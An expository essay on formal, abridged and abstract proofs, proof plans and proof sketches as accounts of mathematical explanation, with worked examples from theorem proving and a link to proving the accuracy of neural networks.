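# Abstract proofs, proof plans and proof sketches as models of explanation

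## Formal proofs, abridged proofs and the question of explanation

An abridged proof is an argument for a mathematical claim that leaves out part of what a full formal proof would contain. Most proofs in journals and textbooks are abridged, because mathematicians skip routine steps and trust the reader to supply them. In lectures and conversation they give only an outline, and they often say that it explains the theorem better than the complete argument. Since about 1980, researchers in automated theorem proving, the part of computer science that builds programs to find proofs, have turned such outlines into exact objects that a program can construct and compare. Their work bears on an old question in the philosophy of mathematics about what an argument needs, beyond being correct, in order to explain. The question has lately returned for neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems,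 since a full proof of how a large network behaves is usually out of reach.

### Formal proofs

*A Science of Reasoning* (Bundy 1991) gives the standard definition of a formal proof as a sequence of formulae, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier formulae by a rule of inference. The language is artificial and the list of permitted steps is fixed, so a purely mechanical process can verify the proof (Harrison 2008).

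A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 shows how formal proofs work. S(x) denotes the number after x, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). The proof uses two axioms for addition, x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). The second axiom, with S(0) for x and 0 for y, gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0). The first axiom gives S(0) + 0 = S(0). Substituting this into the previous equation gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), which is the claim. A program can confirm every line by comparing patterns of symbols, without using their meaning.

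The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* defines a formal system as sound if no deduction in it leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The rule that infers B from "if A then B" and A is sound, but the rule that infers A from "if A then B" and B is not. For example, if a number is a multiple of 4 then it is even, and 6 is even, so the second rule would lead to the false conclusion that 6 is a multiple of 4.

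Conversely, a system is complete if every valid argument has a derivation in it. A system whose only rule lets us pass from "A and B" to A is incomplete, because we cannot derive B from the same premise, although B follows from it. Logicians also call a theory complete, in a second sense, if for every statement in its language, either the statement or its negation is a theorem. A theory with only the first of the two addition axioms above would be incomplete in this second sense, because we could neither prove nor refute 1 + 1 = 2.

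A theory is consistent if no statement and its negation are both provable in it. In an inconsistent theory, every statement has a proof, so a proof is no evidence that a statement is true. For example, ordinary arithmetic becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom 0 = 1, because 0 ≠ 1 is already a theorem. From 0 = 1 it follows that "0 = 1 or 7 is even", because an "or" statement holds if either half does. But 0 ≠ 1 rules out the first half, so 7 is even. The same steps prove any other statement, true or false.

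### Showing that and showing why

Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". Both are logically correct, but only the second kind explains why its conclusion holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) traces the later history of this idea. In the fifth century Proclus used it to criticize Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, which begins by extending one side and considering the angle outside. Proclus objected that the angles have this sum whether or not anyone extends the side, so the outside angle cannot be the reason. In the nineteenth century Bernard Bolzano tried to rebuild parts of analysis and geometry using only proofs that give the ground of their theorems. This led to new mathematics, including a proof of the intermediate value theorem that does not rely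 on pictures of curves.

*Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* (Lange, 2016) gives a pair of proofs that need only school algebra. They concern the numbers formed by taking the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal of a calculator keypad, in either direction, and writing them forwards and then backwards. The bottom row gives 123321. There are sixteen such numbers, and all are divisible by 37.

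One proof divides each of the sixteen numbers by 37 and finds no remainder. The proof is valid, but most people who read it still want to know why 37 divides them all.

The other proof starts from the fact that the three digits are evenly spaced. Call them a, a + d and a + 2d, where d is negative if the digits run downwards. The six-digit number is then

100000a + 10000(a + d) + 1000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a.

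Collecting terms gives 111111a + 12210d, which equals 1221(91a + 10d). Since 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37, the number is a multiple of 37 whatever a and d are.

Philosophers mostly agree that the algebraic proof explains the result and the list of divisions does not, but they disagree about why. Mark Steiner, whose 1978 article began the modern debate, held that an explanatory proof depends on a "characterizing property", one that picks out the objects in question from others in the same family. If we change the property and keep the idea of the proof, we should get a proof of a different theorem. The keypad case fits this fairly well. If we start with four evenly spaced digits instead of three, the same collecting of terms shows that the resulting eight-digit number is always a multiple of 101 (for instance, 12344321 is 101 × 122221), a result that the sixteen divisions do not suggest.

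Kitcher (1989) argues in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* that a proof explains only because it belongs to an "explanatory store", the set of derivations that best systematizes what we believe. The best set is roughly the one that reaches the most conclusions with the fewest patterns of argument, provided the patterns are strict enough that not just any argument fits them. The algebraic proof would belong to the store because writing a number in general form and collecting terms settles many questions about divisibility.

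Lange's own account starts from a striking feature of the theorem, in this case that all sixteen numbers behave alike. A proof explains the theorem if it uses a feature of the same kind in the set-up, and all sixteen numbers share the even spacing of their digits. On this view, if nothing about a theorem stands out, there is no difference between explaining it and merely proving it.

Against Steiner, Lange objects that some explanatory proofs stop working when one tries to vary them. Against Kitcher, he objects that brute-force methods also apply widely yet explain little. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that an "explanatory" proof is only the kind of proof that a given audience wants. Lange replies that a person may want to see the sixteen divisions, see them, and be more curious than before. That seems right about this case, but it does not settle which of the three accounts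 is correct, and none of them has won general acceptance.

Mathematicians act on the distinction, however it should be analysed. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In *Explanation in Mathematics*, D'Alessandro cites a description of its proof as a check of 1,476 sub-cases, and quotes the graph theorist Paul Seymour as still wanting the "real" reason the theorem is true.

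Both proofs about the keypad are complete by ordinary standards, so the difference between them is not that one is abridged. Omitting steps does not by itself make an argument explanatory. If we drop twelve of the sixteen divisions, we have a worse proof that explains as little as before. But if a lecturer skips the algebra and says only that even spacing forces a factor of 37, the audience still seems to get much of the reason, though not a proof. The views in dispute are different accounts of what the audience still gets in such cases.

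A model of explanation in mathematics can address why a theorem is true, which is what Steiner, Kitcher and Lange discuss, or it can explain a proof by making clear why its steps come in the order they do. In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris quote Henri Poincaré's remark that most people who have checked each step of a demonstration do not yet think they have understood it. They hold that understanding a proof is usually a precondition for understanding why its theorem holds. But a reader could understand perfectly why someone chose to prove a theorem by doing sixteen divisions and still not understand why the theorem is true.

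### Ways to stop short of a full proof

One way to abridge a proof is to prove the claim in a simpler theory. Giunchiglia and Walsh (1992) gave the general account of this in *A theory of abstraction*, drawing together earlier work by David Plaisted and others. They define an abstraction as a computable mapping from the statements of the original theory, which they call the ground theory, to those of the simpler one, the abstract theory. Someone planning a trip from Trento to Edinburgh does much the same by choosing flights from Milan through London before working out how to get to the airport in Milan.

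Another way to abridge a proof is to state its strategy and leave out the execution. Alan Bundy introduced proof plans for this purpose in 1988. A proof plan describes which general procedures will build the proof, under what conditions each applies, and what each achieves.

A proof sketch keeps the formal language but includes only the main steps and marks where the others belong. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk proposed formal proof sketches in the early 2000s.

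The last option is to estimate, which gives a best guess instead of the certainty of a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study arguments of this kind, which treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

An opposing view to all of these holds that only a full proof counts as an explanation, and only if it is short. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this view in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for neural networks, where the obvious full proof is impractically long.

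### Neural networks and claims about them

A neural network is a program that turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sums before passing them on. With enough layers, the network can label photographs or continue a text, once the programmer has coded the pictures and words as numbers. A training procedure sets the weights. It starts with random ones and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the outputs on a large set of examples closer to the desired outputs. The engineers can read every weight in the resulting program, but they may have no idea how the program does its job.

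Claims about what such a program does can nonetheless be exact. Let M be the network, let D be a probability distribution over inputs paired with their correct answers, and let f be a score, equal to 1 when the network's output is correct and 0 when it is wrong. The claim that the network is right on at least 99 per cent of inputs then reads

E[f(correct answer, M(input))] ≥ 0.99,

where E stands for the average over inputs drawn from D. This is a mathematical statement about a fixed set of weights, as much a candidate for proof as the claim about the keypad. Gross and colleagues use this form with a general bound b in place of 0.99, and other choices of f cover any other aspect of performance that one can specify precisely.

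For their test case, Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a network on all of them and count the correct answers. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. The count is a proof of a network's exact accuracy, but each such proof takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetical operations, and Gross and colleagues found the method feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers. Every further number multiplies the number of cases by 64. For a language model that reads 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits, far too many for any computer ever to check.

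Engineers therefore test networks on samples. If a network answers 10,000 randomly chosen inputs correctly, its error rate on that distribution is very probably below one in a thousand. This is enough for many purposes, but it is weak evidence about failures that occur once in a billion inputs, and it gives no reason to expect the same performance on inputs from a different distribution. People who want to rely on powerful AI systems worry about both kinds of failure, and knowing why the network succeeds might help to predict them. Even checking every input would not reveal why it succeeds, just as the sixteen divisions verify the theorem about 37 without explaining why it holds.

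### Where the views part

The first disagreement is about whether the gaps in an abridged proof must be fillable. Bundy requires a proof plan to construct its proof when carried out. Giunchiglia and Walsh allow some abstract proofs to have no full version. Under the abstractions they call theorem-increasing, every theorem of the ground theory becomes a theorem of the abstract one, but the abstract theory may also have theorems that match nothing in the ground theory. Christiano and colleagues do not require a full version. Their estimates have to account only for the correlations someone has noticed, whereas a proof has to exclude every correlation that could upset the result.

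Can a proof in a simpler theory be an explanation if that theory is false? Simplifying usually means ignoring some differences, which can introduce contradictions. Giunchiglia and Walsh found that for certain common and useful kinds of abstraction, there is always some consistent set of axioms that the abstraction makes inconsistent. Every claim then has a proof in the abstract theory, including "7 is even", and it is hard to see at first how such a proof could explain anything.

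The accounts also differ on whether a person must be able to follow the result. Hamami and Morris require this by definition, since on their account someone understands a proof only by reconstructing its plan. Bundy would draw ideas for proof plans from mathematicians' intuitions, then revise the plans by other standards, such as how many proofs they cover and how little search they leave. A short proof in the sense of Gross and colleagues includes the record of a computation. In one of their more successful cases, that record runs to some 33 million arithmetical operations, which is a tiny fraction of what the complete check requires but still far more than anyone could read.

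## The view that an explanation is a proof in a simpler theory

Giunchiglia and Walsh thought that mathematicians set details aside when they outline a proof, and that a program could do the same by translating the claim into a simpler theory and proving it there. The simpler proof would serve as an outline of the full one. They expected such outlines to help with explanation, although researchers first developed them to save time in the search for proofs.

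Planning programs of the 1960s and 1970s solved a simplified problem first and used the solution as a guide to the real one. David Plaisted's *Theorem Proving with Abstraction* (1981) developed a theory of this technique for one family of theorem provers. Giunchiglia and Walsh's *Abstract Theorem Proving* (1989) extended the theory to formal systems in general, and they published the full account in 1992.

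### Mapping one theory to another

Giunchiglia and Walsh define an abstraction as a computable mapping between two theories. The mapping need not lead to a simpler theory, although that is its purpose. They include simplicity in their informal description of abstraction and leave its analysis to later papers.

They classify abstractions by what happens to theorems:

- An abstraction is theorem-increasing (TI) if the translation of every ground theorem is an abstract theorem.
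- It is theorem-decreasing (TD) if a statement is a ground theorem whenever its translation is an abstract theorem.
- It is theorem-constant (TC) if it is both TI and TD.

Suppose the only axiom of the ground theory is "a is a bottle", and the translation replaces both "bottle" and "box" with "container". The axiom becomes "a is a container". This abstraction is TI, because making the same replacement in every line of a ground proof gives an abstract proof. It is not TD, because "a is a box" also translates to "a is a container", which is an abstract theorem, but "a is a box" is not a theorem of the ground theory.

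One TD abstraction starts from the theory of addition in which 1 + 1 = 2 has a short proof. It leaves every statement unchanged but deletes the axiom x + S(y) = S(x + y). Anything that follows from the remaining axiom also followed before, but 1 + 1 = 2 no longer has a proof.

Renaming is a simple TC abstraction. If we replace "bottle" with "flask" throughout a ground theory that does not already use "flask", the new theory has the same theorems except for that word.

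Most abstractions in the literature are TI, and most of these simplify a theory in one of a few ways. Some merge several predicates into one, as with "container". Others merge objects, as when Jerry Hobbs proposed replacing continuous time with a series of separate moments. Others drop some of a predicate's arguments or remove conditions from rules. Giunchiglia and Walsh advise simplifying only the subject matter and leaving "and", "or" and "not" unchanged, because even a small change to the logic can make a theory inconsistent.

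Theorem provers favour TI abstractions because they look for an abstract proof first and turn to the ground theory only if they find one. If an abstraction is TD but not TC, some ground theorem has a translation with no abstract proof, so a program that works in this order will never prove that theorem. Larry Wos and colleagues found a limit of this kind in a prover for group theory. Their TD abstraction, which replaced functions with predicates, worked well, but the program could not prove theorems that depend on a function's value existing or being unique.

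A TI abstraction loses no theorems, but an abstract proof only suggests that the ground claim holds. Bundy, Giunchiglia and Walsh (1990), in *Building Abstractions*, call such abstractions "truthful", which is slightly misleading. But if the translation of a statement has no abstract proof, the statement cannot be a ground theorem, and a program can stop trying to prove it. Herbert Gelernter's 1959 geometry program used diagrams this way. Whatever follows from the axioms of geometry is true in any diagram that satisfies them, so the program could discard a subgoal that was false in its diagram.

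A TC abstraction loses no theorems and lets us trust every abstract proof, but it seldom makes anything easier. Many interesting theories are undecidable, meaning that no program can tell, for every statement, whether it is a theorem. If a TC abstraction translated such a theory into a decidable one, we could settle any ground statement by computing its translation and running the decision program on the result, so the ground theory would be decidable after all. An abstraction that makes an undecidable theory decidable must therefore lose theorems or add some that do not belong. A TC abstraction may still simplify a theory less drastically by shortening some proofs, though Giunchiglia and Walsh think that this happens only in special cases.

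### Plaisted's abstractions

Plaisted worked with resolution, a method of proof by contradiction. A resolution prover adds the negation of the goal to the axioms and rewrites everything as clauses, which are "or" statements such as "p or q" and "not p or r". When one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the prover may cancel the pair and join what is left. The two clauses above yield "q or r". If the prover reaches the empty clause, which stands for a contradiction, it has proved the goal. A shorter clause subsumes a longer one that contains it, as "q" subsumes "q or r", because the longer clause is true whenever the shorter one is.

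What Plaisted called ordinary abstractions translate each clause into a set of clauses, under three conditions:

- The empty clause translates only into itself.
- If clause C subsumes clause D, then each translation of D has some translation of C that subsumes it.
- If C and D yield E by resolution, then for each translation of E, some translation of C and some translation of D yield a clause that subsumes it.

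Weak abstractions relax the last condition, so a step can disappear. Suppose we delete p wherever it occurs. The clauses "p or q" and "not p or r" become "q" and "r". Deriving "q or r" takes a step in the ground theory, but none in the abstract theory, because "q" already subsumes "q or r".

Plaisted showed that under both ordinary and weak abstractions, there is always an abstract proof no longer than the shortest ground proof. Giunchiglia and Walsh's classes cover more cases but lack this guarantee. They wanted to include the planning program ABSTRIPS, which fails Plaisted's subsumption requirement because it removes a condition from some statements and not from others. Their proof that its abstraction is TI turns each ground proof into an abstract proof that is, if anything, longer. They hoped that shorter abstract proofs would usually exist too, but acknowledged that one can always invent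 a theory in which none does.

### The cycle, worked on a shut door

*Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) describes ABSTRIPS, a program that built plans out of actions. Each action has effects and preconditions, which must hold before the action can be performed. ABSTRIPS first made a plan that respected only the most important preconditions, then restored the others in stages.

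ABSTRIPS ranked preconditions by importance, giving each a number called its criticality. Conditions that no action can change have the highest criticality, and those that are easy to change have the lowest. Sacerdoti's method needed some input from the user, and Bundy and colleagues proposed an automatic replacement. Every condition starts at 1, and each way of bringing it about lowers the number, by the same formula that gives the resistance of several resistors in parallel. In one of their examples, a monkey has to reach some bananas. No action makes an object climbable, so "climbable" stays at 1. One action puts the monkey on top of something, so "on" falls to a half. Three rules end with something at a certain place, so "at" falls to a quarter, and a planner would leave location until late.

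In *The Inevitability of Inconsistent Abstract Spaces*, Giunchiglia and Walsh (1993) illustrate the abstraction with the action of going through a door. The abstract version of the action drops the requirement that the door be open. A small problem with two rooms is enough to show the rest of the cycle.

A robot is in room A. The door to room B is shut, and the goal is to get the robot into room B. Let s stand for any situation and s₀ for the situation at the start. Let push(s) be the situation after the robot pushes the door open in s, and go(s) the situation after it goes through. The ground theory has five axioms:

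1. in(A, s₀)
2. not open(s₀)
3. If in(A, s) and open(s), then in(B, go(s)).
4. If in(A, s), then open(push(s)).
5. If in(A, s), then in(A, push(s)).

Without Axiom 5, we could not prove that the robot is still in room A after pushing the door. The goal is to prove that in(B, s) holds for some situation s.

We first abstract the problem by removing "open" from the preconditions in axiom 3, since opening a door is easy and "open" therefore has low criticality. Axiom 3 becomes "If in(A, s), then in(B, go(s))". The goal and the other axioms stay the same.

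Next we prove the goal in the abstract theory. Axiom 1 and the shortened axiom 3 give in(B, go(s₀)) immediately. The abstract plan has a single action, going through the door.

Then we map the proof back. We keep its main steps, restore the full version of axiom 3, and put a blank where the abstract proof had s₀, because the robot may have to do something else before it sets off. The mapped-back plan is

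in(A, __), then in(B, go(__)).

This is not yet a proof, since axiom 3 also requires open(__). We cannot fill the blank with s₀, because the door is shut at the start.

Finally, we fill the gaps. Axiom 4 gives open(push(s₀)) and axiom 5 gives in(A, push(s₀)), so we can write push(s₀) in the blank. Axiom 3 then gives in(B, go(push(s₀))). The finished plan is to push the door open and go through it.

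The repair works because opening the door does not interfere with the rest of the plan. If the only switch for the door were in room B, the abstract proof would be the same, but we could not turn it into a ground proof. Plaisted called such abstract proofs false proofs.

Criticality seems a sensible guide to what a planner can put off, but a less obvious guide to what an explanation can leave out. If we ask how the robot can get to room B, "It can go through the door" may be all we need to hear. But if the robot has failed to get there and we ask why, the answer may be that the door was shut, and the abstraction removes the condition that the door is open.

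Mapping back the plan for the door involved few choices. *Tree Subsumption* (Giunchiglia and Walsh, 1992) gives an example with more. Its abstraction turns "box", "bottle" and "glass" into "container", and both "movable" and "graspable" into "shiftable". The goal is to prove that a is movable and graspable. In the abstract theory, a is a container and containers are shiftable, so a is shiftable, and therefore "shiftable and shiftable". Mapping this back means choosing one of three words for "container" in two places and one of two words for "shiftable" in two places, which gives 36 possible outlines. Giunchiglia and Walsh use blanks here too, and fill them only when the ground proof settles the choice. In the finished proof, a is a bottle, bottles are graspable, and graspable things are movable. The last fact has no counterpart in the abstract proof, because in the abstract theory it becomes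 "shiftable things are shiftable".

### Proofs of the same shape

Mapping back is useful only if the abstract proof has roughly the same shape as some ground proof. Giunchiglia and Walsh made this idea exact with a relation between whole proofs, which they call tree subsumption. They treat a proof as a tree, with the theorem at the bottom, the axioms and assumptions at the top, and every other statement directly below the ones from which it follows. One tree subsumes another if we can pair each of its nodes with a different node of the other tree in such a way that

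- paired nodes carry the same statement, and
- one node is below another exactly when its partner is below the other's partner.

A tree that subsumes a proof is an outline of that proof. In effect, an outline is what remains after deleting statements and keeping the rest in order. Suppose a proof derives c from a and b, and then d from c. Deleting c gives an outline that goes straight from a and b to d. A tree that goes from a to b and from b to d is not an outline of this proof, because b does not depend on a in the original.

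The Diamond Lemma is a more realistic example. Imagine a set of points with one-way steps between them and no endless paths. Suppose that whenever a single step leads from some point to each of two others, a single step leads from each of those to a common point. The lemma states that the same is true of longer paths, so that if paths lead from a to both b and c, then paths also lead from b and c to a common point. David Barker-Plummer and Sidney Bailin wrote a program called Grover that finds a proof with the help of a diagram. Giunchiglia and Walsh collect its main subgoals into an outline, which in words is as follows:

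1. The path to b starts with a step from a to some point d, and the path to c starts with a step from a to some point e.
2. Steps lead from d and e to a common point f.
3. Paths lead from f and c to a common point g.
4. Paths lead from b and g to a common point h.
5. Paths lead from b and c to h.

Each line stands for several steps of the formal proof. To reach the last line, for instance, we join the path from c to g to the path from g to h. Anyone who draws the points can see how the two paths come together again. But the outline omits the induction that justifies lines 3 and 4, so it does not show why f and c must lead to a common point.

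In this case the outline comes from a diagram. Giunchiglia and Walsh call the class of abstractions that yield outlines PI, for "proof increasing". An abstraction is PI if, for every ground proof of a theorem, some abstract proof of the translated theorem subsumes the translated ground proof. Every PI abstraction is also TI, because it provides an abstract proof for every ground theorem.

Other researchers had already compared the shapes of proofs. Plaisted's version required the abstract proof to be as deep as the ground proof, so it could not skip a level. Yamamoto (1987), in *An Anatomy of Abstraction*, proposed a definition that takes account of the substitutions for variables in a proof, to avoid false proofs.

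The PI condition ensures that every ground proof has an outline in the abstract theory, but not that every abstract proof outlines some ground proof. In the door example, the abstract proof contains in(B, go(s₀)), which we cannot prove in the ground theory because the door is shut at the start. Only the mapped-back version, with push(s₀) in the blank, outlines the finished proof. The condition also does not ensure that an outline is short. Every tree subsumes itself, so if we can always get an abstract proof by translating a ground proof line by line, the abstraction is PI even if no shorter abstract proof exists.

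### From shape to explanation

Whether an outline explains a theorem depends more on the shape of the proof than on the mere existence of an abstract proof. Gelernter's diagrams are an example. The move from geometry to a diagram is TI, since every theorem is true in the diagram. To check whether two angles are equal, we can measure them, and the measurement is the entire "proof" in the simpler setting. It gives us some reason to believe that the angles are equal, but it doesn't show which facts make them equal. Giunchiglia and Walsh make a similar point about search, where they see no obvious way to use such a calculation to guide a proof.

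We learn something about why a theorem holds from an outline that subsumes a proof of it. The outline's statements are steps in that proof, and each depends on the same earlier steps as it does there. We can therefore ask about any gap and expect an answer that doesn't change the rest of the outline.

However, a tree can subsume a proof without explaining the theorem. A tree that contains only the theorem subsumes every proof of it, so the bare statement counts as an outline under the definition. A longer outline may be no better if the proof behind it explains little. For example, a bare list of the sixteen keypad results would subsume the proof by division. Tree subsumption seems to me a good account of how an outline can pass on the reasons in a proof, but it does not identify the steps that matter or distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that do not.

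Giunchiglia and Walsh make the positive case for outlines as explanations most directly in *An Abstract Proof Checker*, a paper about software. They argue that a shorter proof is easier to understand and explain, and that a proof system should be able to describe its proofs without inessential details, as mathematicians do. In their main example, an abstraction that Bundy had suggested cut a proof related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem from 59 steps to 30, and every remaining step corresponded to an important step of the original. In *An Incompleteness Theorem via Abstraction*, Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues (1996) conclude from a later version of the experiment that abstraction can make proofs easier to understand. That is plausible, but counting steps measures only a proof's length, and a short proof can be harder to follow than a long one.

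Giunchiglia and Walsh also expected analogous proofs to have similar abstractions, so that one outline might serve for several theorems. Work by Woody Bledsoe's group at the University of Texas gave some evidence for this. Their program extracted a plan from the proof of one theorem about resolution and used it to prove a similar theorem about a more restricted form of resolution. If outlines often carry over to similar theorems, Kitcher would have a reason to call them explanatory too, since on his account an argument explains by fitting one of a small stock of patterns that cover many conclusions.

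### Does abstraction save time?

In theory, an outline can greatly reduce the search for a proof. Suppose that a prover has ten options at each step and that the proof it needs has twelve steps. A blind search may have to try 10¹² sequences. If an outline supplies three evenly spaced intermediate statements, the prover has four gaps of three steps each and needs to try at most 4 × 10³ sequences, or 4,000. As long as the gaps stay the same size, the work grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Richard Korf showed that abstraction can, in the best case, turn an exponential search into a linear one in roughly this way. The calculation above leaves out the time needed to find the outline. It also assumes that the prover can fill each gap separately and that the outline belongs to a real proof.

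The results in practice were mixed. Sacerdoti reported significant gains in problem-solving power for ABSTRIPS, but *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* later showed that the gains depend on the problem. The program's method assumes that the conditions it sets aside are independent of one another, and where they are not, abstraction can make the planner slower. In theorem proving, Plaisted found some reductions in search time but wrote that "usually the performance was disappointing". Giunchiglia and Walsh found savings in many but not all of their experiments, and their theoretical model also contains cases in which abstraction takes more time than it saves. A program has to spend time constructing the abstract theory, and it may drop the wrong details or waste effort on false proofs.

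Giunchiglia and Walsh concluded that abstraction is too weak to guide a search by itself, so they put a person in charge. They added an abstract proof checker to GETFOL, an interactive program that checks formal proofs. The user chooses the abstraction, builds the abstract proof, and decides how to map it back, while the program checks the steps and keeps the records. The user's judgement therefore settles choices that would otherwise become too numerous to manage, such as which of the 36 outlines to pursue in the container example.

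Bundy and colleagues report that this approach worked on a theorem that the automatic prover OTTER did not prove from the same ground axioms, even after producing some 30 million clauses. This is weaker evidence for abstraction than it may appear, because the successful attempt also had human guidance, which might have been enough on its own.

An intelligible outline matters much more when a person is in charge, because the user has to understand it well enough to see how to fill each gap. In 1992 Giunchiglia and Walsh were still mapping proofs back and filling the gaps by hand. An outline helped only to a limited extent, because it lists the intermediate statements to prove but not the methods for proving them.

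## The view that an explanation is the plan behind a proof

Alan Bundy held that explaining a proof means giving its plan. He wanted the plan to record which procedures produce the proof and why each is the right one to use at that point.

Bundy's argument starts from what logic leaves out. A formal proof shows how each line follows from earlier ones. Bundy accepts this as a low-level explanation, but he lists six familiar facts about mathematics that it cannot account for:

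- Mathematicians distinguish understanding each step of a proof from understanding the whole.
- They recognise families of proofs with a common structure.
- They use proofs they already know to find new ones.
- They regard some steps as interesting and others as standard.
- They often have an intuition that a conjecture is true, and the intuition is sometimes wrong.
- Students who see the same proofs learn different amounts from them.

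Proof plans fit the first four observations well. A family consists of the proofs that one plan can produce, and a plan that worked before may also work for a new conjecture. Standard steps follow the plan, and interesting steps depart from it. The other two observations need more interpretation. A fallible intuition could be a plan that someone has formed but not yet carried out, and a student who learns little from a proof may have followed every step but missed the plan.

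### Tactics, methods and plans

A tactic is a program that builds part of a formal proof by applying rules of inference. We can try a tactic anywhere, even where it doesn't help. A method therefore specifies the conditions under which a tactic applies and the effects it has when it succeeds. A proof plan arranges methods so that the effects of earlier ones satisfy the conditions of later ones.

Bundy developed this scheme by studying a program by Robert Boyer and J Moore that was good at proofs by induction. In *The Use of Explicit Plans to Guide Inductive Proofs* (1988), he says the published descriptions did not always make clear why the program's rules of thumb worked, or why it applied them in a particular order. He wanted an account that would explain the order and predict when the rules would fail.

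To prove a claim about every natural number by induction, we first prove it for 0, which is the base case. In the step case, we assume the claim holds for an arbitrary number n and prove it for n + 1. The assumption is called the induction hypothesis.

Bundy's first example is the theorem x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z. He defines addition slightly differently, but the axioms from the proof of 1 + 1 = 2 serve just as well: x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). The plan uses four methods:

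1. **Induction** applies when the available equations can simplify the resulting cases. These axioms simplify a sum when its second number is 0 or has the form S(y). Only z is always on the right of a plus sign, so the method chooses z. Its effect is to produce a base case and a step case.
2. **Evaluation** deals with the base case. Both x + (y + 0) and (x + y) + 0 simplify to x + y.
3. **Rippling** applies when the goal of the step case resembles the hypothesis but has something extra in it, in this case S(z) in place of z. Its effect is to bring a copy of the hypothesis together inside the goal. The two sides become S(x + (y + z)) and S((x + y) + z).
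4. **Fertilization** applies when the goal contains such a copy. It uses the hypothesis to replace x + (y + z) with (x + y) + z, and the two sides are then identical.

The program CLAM builds plans like this one by matching effects to conditions, then passes the corresponding tactics to another program, Oyster, which constructs the formal proof. Richardson and Bundy (1999), in *Proof Planning Methods as Schemas*, report that the plan for a similar theorem about multiplication applied 17 methods, while the formal proof had 665 steps. They add that the reasoning in a plan need not be sound, because the formal system checks the result. A bad plan can therefore waste time, but it cannot lead to a formal proof of a false statement.

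### Two ways to reverse a list

In *A Critique of Proof Planning* (2002), Bundy works through a harder example about two programs that reverse lists. Let nil be the empty list, let h :: t be the list whose first item is h and whose remaining items form the list t, and let k ++ l be the list k followed by the list l. The first program, rev, leaves the empty list as it is. For any other list, it reverses everything after the first item and then puts that item at the end:

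rev(h :: t) = rev(t) ++ (h :: nil).

The second program, qrev, takes two lists and moves items one at a time from the front of the first to the front of the second, as we might reverse a pile of cards by dealing them onto the table:

qrev(h :: t, l) = qrev(t, h :: l).

Once the first list is empty, qrev returns the second. Starting with a, b and c, it goes through

qrev(a :: b :: c :: nil, nil) = qrev(b :: c :: nil, a :: nil) = qrev(c :: nil, b :: a :: nil) = qrev(nil, c :: b :: a :: nil),

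and returns c :: b :: a :: nil. For a list of 1,000 items, qrev needs about 1,000 moves. Under the usual definition of ++, rev needs about half a million, because it has to run through a list every time it adds an item to the end.

A programmer who wants to replace rev with qrev needs to know that they give the same answer. This is the special theorem, rev(k) = qrev(k, nil). The general theorem is rev(k) ++ l = qrev(k, l), for all lists k and l.

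The general theorem has a straightforward proof by induction on k. In the base case, k is nil and both sides equal l. In the step case, the hypothesis is that rev(t) ++ L = qrev(t, L) for every list L. The goal is rev(h :: t) ++ l = qrev(h :: t, l).

Rippling marks the places where the goal differs from the hypothesis and moves the differences out of the way, leaving everything else as it was. With the differences in braces, the proof runs as follows:

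1. rev({h ::} t) ++ l = qrev({h ::} t, l)
2. (rev(t) {++ (h :: nil)}) ++ l = qrev(t, {h ::} l)
3. rev(t) ++ ({(h :: nil) ++} l) = qrev(t, {h ::} l)
4. rev(t) ++ ({h ::} l) = qrev(t, {h ::} l)

Line 2 applies the definitions of rev and qrev. Line 3 regroups the left side using (x ++ y) ++ z = x ++ (y ++ z). Line 4 follows because joining a one-item list to l puts that item at the front of l. If we delete everything in braces, all four lines become rev(t) ++ l = qrev(t, l), which has the form of the hypothesis. By line 4, both differences have moved next to l. The hypothesis allows any list in that position, which Bundy calls a sink, so we can take L to be h :: l, which completes the proof.

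An ordinary program could regroup the left side back and forth forever. Rippling allows a step only if it preserves the form of the hypothesis and moves the differences towards their destination, so the process always stops and often needs no search. Richardson and Bundy argue that the same restrictions make the proof easier to understand, since the reader knows the goal and can see each step bring the proof closer to it.

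The special theorem is harder to prove, even though it is less general. Its induction hypothesis is rev(t) = qrev(t, nil), and its goal is rev(h :: t) = qrev(h :: t, nil). The left side becomes rev(t) ++ (h :: nil). The right side would become qrev(t, h :: nil), but the hypothesis covers only qrev(t, nil). Rippling gets stuck because the hypothesis has no sink for h.

Andrew Ireland introduced critics in 1992 to deal with such failures. A critic has conditions like those of a method, but they describe a way in which the method can fail, and the critic has instructions for a repair in place of a tactic. In this case a rule for qrev matches the goal, but the h that it would move has nowhere to go. The repair is to put a new variable l where a sink should be. The critic does not yet know how l should enter the theorem, so it proposes

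F(rev(k), l) = qrev(k, G(l)),

where F and G are unknown. CLAM then tries the induction again and lets the proof determine them. After one step, the left side is F(rev(t) ++ (h :: nil), l). The regrouping rule can apply to this only if F joins its first argument to another list. If it does, the left side becomes rev(t) ++ (h :: M), where M is still unknown, and the right side is qrev(t, h :: G(l)). These match the hypothesis if M and G(l) are both simply l. The conjecture is now rev(k) ++ l = qrev(k, l), which is the general theorem. Setting l to nil gives the special theorem, because joining nil to a list changes nothing.

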